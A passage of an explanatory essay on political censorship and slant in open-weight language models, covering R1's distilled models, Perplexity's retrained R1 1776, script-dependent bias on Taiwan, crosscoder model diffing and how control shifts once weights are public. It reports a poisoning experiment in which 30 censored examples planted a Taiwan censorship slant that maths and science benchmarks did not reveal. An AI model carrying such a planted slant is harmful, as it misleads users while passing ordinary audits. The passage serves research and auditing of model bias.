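DeepSeek made the six smaller models by distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. It trained Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 examples. The small models became much better at mathematics and programming, but they censored at most 30 of the 10,030 questions. The most likely reason is that few of the examples concerned Chinese politics. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (Ko, 2026) cites this research as showing that R1's censorship passes to models distilled from it, but the figures show that very little did.

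More censorship could have passed on if DeepSeek had chosen other training examples. Naseh and colleagues added 30 censored answers about Taiwan to 1,000 ordinary training examples and trained a small Qwen model on the result. The model then censored its answers to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan and to some questions on other sensitive subjects. Its scores on mathematics and science tests stayed about the same, so a company that checked only those tests would have missed the censorship.

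Perplexity, which sells an AI search service, retrained the full-sized R1. According to eWeek, Perplexity's team wrote that they couldn't use R1's reasoning "without first mitigating its bias and censorship." A company that sells answers has a stronger reason to care about this than a taxi company that uses Qwen. Perplexity identified about 300 censored topics and assembled 40,000 prompts on them in several languages. The retrained model censored none of its answers to 10,030 questions.

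Perplexity's download page for *R1 1776* describes the model's answers as "unbiased, accurate, and factual". But the political test it reports measured how often the model dodged a question or gave an overly sanitized answer. A model that answered every question frankly could pass even if some of its answers were wrong.

Naseh and colleagues compared the accuracy of the original R1 and R1 1776. They found a way to get the original R1 to answer most of the questions properly, and used two OpenAI models to judge which answers were more accurate. GPT-4.1 rated the original R1's answers more accurate 58% of the time, and o3 did so 62.5%. In one answer, R1 1776 described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the 1989 protests and an author of Charter 08, a manifesto for democratic reform. GPT-4.1 rated both claims false.

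The judges only chose the better of two answers, so these percentages don't show how accurate either model was. They do suggest that the original R1 still had much of the relevant knowledge in its weights, and that its post-training had kept that knowledge out of its answers. Retraining also shifted decisions from DeepSeek to Perplexity, since someone had to choose the 300 topics and the replies to reward.

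### Models that answer everything and still take a side

Many people who download models choose versions that volunteers have altered to no longer refuse requests. Some expect these "uncensored" versions to be free of political slant too. Ko (2026), in *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased*, tested this on questions about Taiwan, which has its own elected government but is claimed by China's. Ko, a university teacher, is also a member of Taiwan's parliament and so has a stake in the subject.

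The October study compared two models, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next and Nemotron 3.5 Bolt from the American chip company Nvidia, with altered copies of themselves. Each model judged 22 pairs of statements. Most pairs set the Taiwanese side's position on the island's status against Beijing's, and three concerned the events of 1989. Each pair appeared in English, in the Traditional characters used in Taiwan and in the Simplified characters used on the mainland. Ko made the Simplified version by converting the Traditional one character by character, so the wording stayed the same.

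The score for a pair is

probability of agreeing with the Taiwanese side − probability of agreeing with Beijing's side.

A model that always agrees with the first statement and never with the second scores +1, and a model that does the reverse scores −1. A score near 0 can mean that the model agrees with both.

Nvidia's original model averaged +0.57 in English, +0.58 in Traditional characters and +0.05 in Simplified ones. Its probability of agreeing that Taiwan is part of the People's Republic of China was 0.06 in Traditional characters and 0.91 in Simplified. The altered copy's scores differed from these by at most 0.06. The alteration mainly made the model more likely to agree with statements from either side.

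Qwen changed more. The altered copy no longer refused any question about 1989, and its scores moved toward the Taiwanese side by 0.21 to 0.34. But it still agreed, in English and in both Chinese scripts, that Taiwan is part of the People's Republic. It also used the Chinese government's official names for the events of 1989 without attributing them to the government.

The models judged similar statements about Japan, New Zealand and South Korea alike in every script, so they weren't simply worse at reading one script. Training text is a more likely cause. In a sample of 740,000 Chinese web documents, passages about Taiwan in Simplified characters used Beijing's terms 3.7 times as often as passages in Traditional characters. This fits the experiment in which Chinese state news changed Llama's answers.

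Post-training may have contributed in Nvidia's case. The company lists material generated by Chinese models among its post-training data, though its documentation doesn't show whether this material affects answers about Taiwan. Nvidia also says it tested for unwanted bias only in English, where the model scored well.

A copy that no longer refuses requests but still has the original model's slant gives users no sign that anything is missing, and the "uncensored" label may make people trust it more. Many users of such copies would still count among those who receive the original account in the earlier calculation of a developer's reach.

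The slant can be easy to override once somebody knows about it. A four-sentence system prompt raised the altered Qwen's scores to between +0.93 and +0.97. The study covers only two models, both heavily compressed to run on a single graphics card, and the full-sized versions might behave differently.

The importance of script also casts doubt on part of Ko's February study, which asked 17 models ten questions about Taiwan in Chinese and English. Fifteen of the models answered differently in the two languages. DeepSeek's chat model passed five questions in Chinese but only one in English, and two other Chinese models did slightly worse in English. Ko took the lower English scores as a sign that the companies had deliberately tuned their models to spread Beijing's position abroad.

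Another possible explanation is that the Chinese questions were in Traditional characters, and Simplified ones might have lowered the Chinese scores too. Ko cites a test in which Kimi K3, the predecessor of the leading open-weight model, passed all ten questions in Traditional characters but only one in Simplified. The October study also found that scoring rules of this kind fail some answers merely for reporting or denying Beijing's claim.

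### What outsiders can find inside a model

Public weights allow people outside the company to study a model's internal activity as well as its answers. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, developed a way to find what one model has and another lacks:

1. Two models read the same text, and the researchers record the activity inside each.
2. They train a separate program to describe both records with one long list of features, which are patterns of activity that tend to accompany a particular subject or behavior. They reserve part of the list for each model alone.
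3. Automated tools suggest what each reserved feature stands for.
4. The researchers strengthen or weaken the feature and see how the model's answers change.

Researchers used a program to compare Alibaba's Qwen3-8B with a small Llama model from Meta, without telling it to look for politics. They found a feature in Qwen tied to the Chinese Communist Party's positions, and adjusting it switched censorship and pro-government answers on and off. They also found a feature in Llama tied to American exceptionalism, the belief that the United States is uniquely good or important. Strengthening it made Llama produce claims of American superiority, but weakening it had no effect that they could interpret.

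This helps with a weakness of ordinary audits, which find only the slants that someone thinks to ask about. An auditor who found the Llama feature would know to test the model's answers about American history, even if every earlier test had been about China.

However, the method looks for differences between models, so a slant that both had absorbed from the same web text would probably be listed as shared and wouldn't stand out. A feature also doesn't show where a slant came from. A second comparison found a Communist Party feature in a small DeepSeek model built on Qwen3-8B, and it could have come from Alibaba's training, DeepSeek's or both. The earlier distilled models hardly ever censored, so it would also help to know how often this feature affects ordinary answers.

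Finding a slant doesn't guarantee that anyone can remove it. Ko tried and failed to remove the difference between the two Chinese scripts by adjusting the models' internal activity. A similar adjustment aimed at the models' overall stance moved scores on new statements toward the Taiwanese side by only 0.04 to 0.06. Reversing that adjustment moved the scores further.

Both researchers worked with Anthropic, which doesn't publish Claude's weights, so outsiders can't make the same comparison with Claude. Independent research on slants inside models will therefore mostly cover open-weight ones, and a long list of documented slants in Qwen and Llama isn't evidence that closed models have fewer.

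### What a developer can't take back

Once a model's weights are public, its developer can't ban a propagandist who runs a copy elsewhere, but a hosting company may be able to. Many customers rent access to open-weight models from these companies, which can turn customers away. But OpenRouter alone listed 131 hosts in 2026, up from 78 a year earlier, and several often compete to offer the same model, so a propagandist banned by one host can go to another. A ban would work only if all the hosts recognized the same customer and agreed to refuse them, and even then the propagandist could buy a computer and run the model privately.

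Corrections spread slowly when weights are public, because the developer can't update the copies other people run. Suppose a developer discovers that its model gives a false account of a massacre and publishes a corrected version. If the people running the old version replace a tenth of the remaining copies every month (an invented rate), 28% of those copies (0.9¹²) will still be in use a year later. On a closed service, the developer could replace the model for everyone in a day.

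In the week to November 22, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash-1017 handled 65 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, and plain V4.1-Flash handled 15.4 trillion. If "1017" means October 17, about a fifth of the two versions' combined traffic still went to the older one five weeks after the update. Users may have had good reasons to stay, such as having tested their software with it.

The delay affects the two powers differently. Most operators who pass on a false account by accident would presumably accept a correction if they heard of it. Someone who runs a model to spread propaganda wouldn't, so releasing a safer version later doesn't weaken the copy they already have.

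A developer's best chance to fix a problem is before it releases the weights. Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own services in late October and promised the weights by November 4. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that before that, the company measured the model's ability to write code that exploits security flaws and deliberately reduced it. A company could test for political slant or skill at manipulation at the same stage. It is less clear whether it could make a model less persuasive without making it worse at explaining things, since both depend on producing relevant facts quickly. Others could also retrain the published model to restore what the company had removed.

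The permanence of copies can also protect users. People with a copy of R1 1776 can keep using it to answer questions about Tiananmen Square, whatever DeepSeek or Perplexity later decides. Its download page recorded 57,030 downloads in one month and linked to 11 further retrained versions and 12 compressed ones.

### Who holds each power after release

How much control a government keeps depends largely on whether a company puts its censorship in the model's weights or in its app. Foreign copies of R1 repeated Beijing's stock statements but lacked the app's filters. Public weights can also weaken the government's control within China. Few people there could run a private copy of R1 1776, because R1's 671 billion parameters require powerful hardware, but smaller models with fewer restrictions are easy to run.

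Closed developers may also have some influence over models trained on their models' answers. Wang reports that in February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using large numbers of fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers for training. If the three companies did this, their open-weight models may have learned some of Claude's account of events along with its skills. The distilled versions of R1 suggest that this would depend on how many of the collected answers dealt with those events.

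The table compares publishing a capable model's weights with keeping the same model closed.

| | Power to persuade others | Power to set a copied model's starting account |
|---|---|---|
| Closed developers | Lose most of their technical lead. Keep their audiences and can still change their own models' answers at any time. | Lose influence over people who move to products built on open weights. |
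| Open-weight developers | Lose the ability to stop others from using the model for propaganda. | Gain reach wherever others leave the answers alone. Lose the ability to correct those copies. |
| States that govern open-weight developers | Gain a tool for their own campaigns, as do their rivals. Lose the option of ordering one company to cut a user off. | Gain influence abroad if their rules shaped the weights. Lose influence at home if people run altered copies. |
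| Small groups | Gain the most, because nobody can withdraw the model. Still have to find an audience. | Gain control over their own copies. Gain wider influence only if other people adopt their version. |
| Users | Gain a model that they can instruct themselves. Lose the protection of a company that can ban manipulators. | Gain a choice of accounts and the findings of outside researchers. Benefit little if they never learn which model a product uses. |
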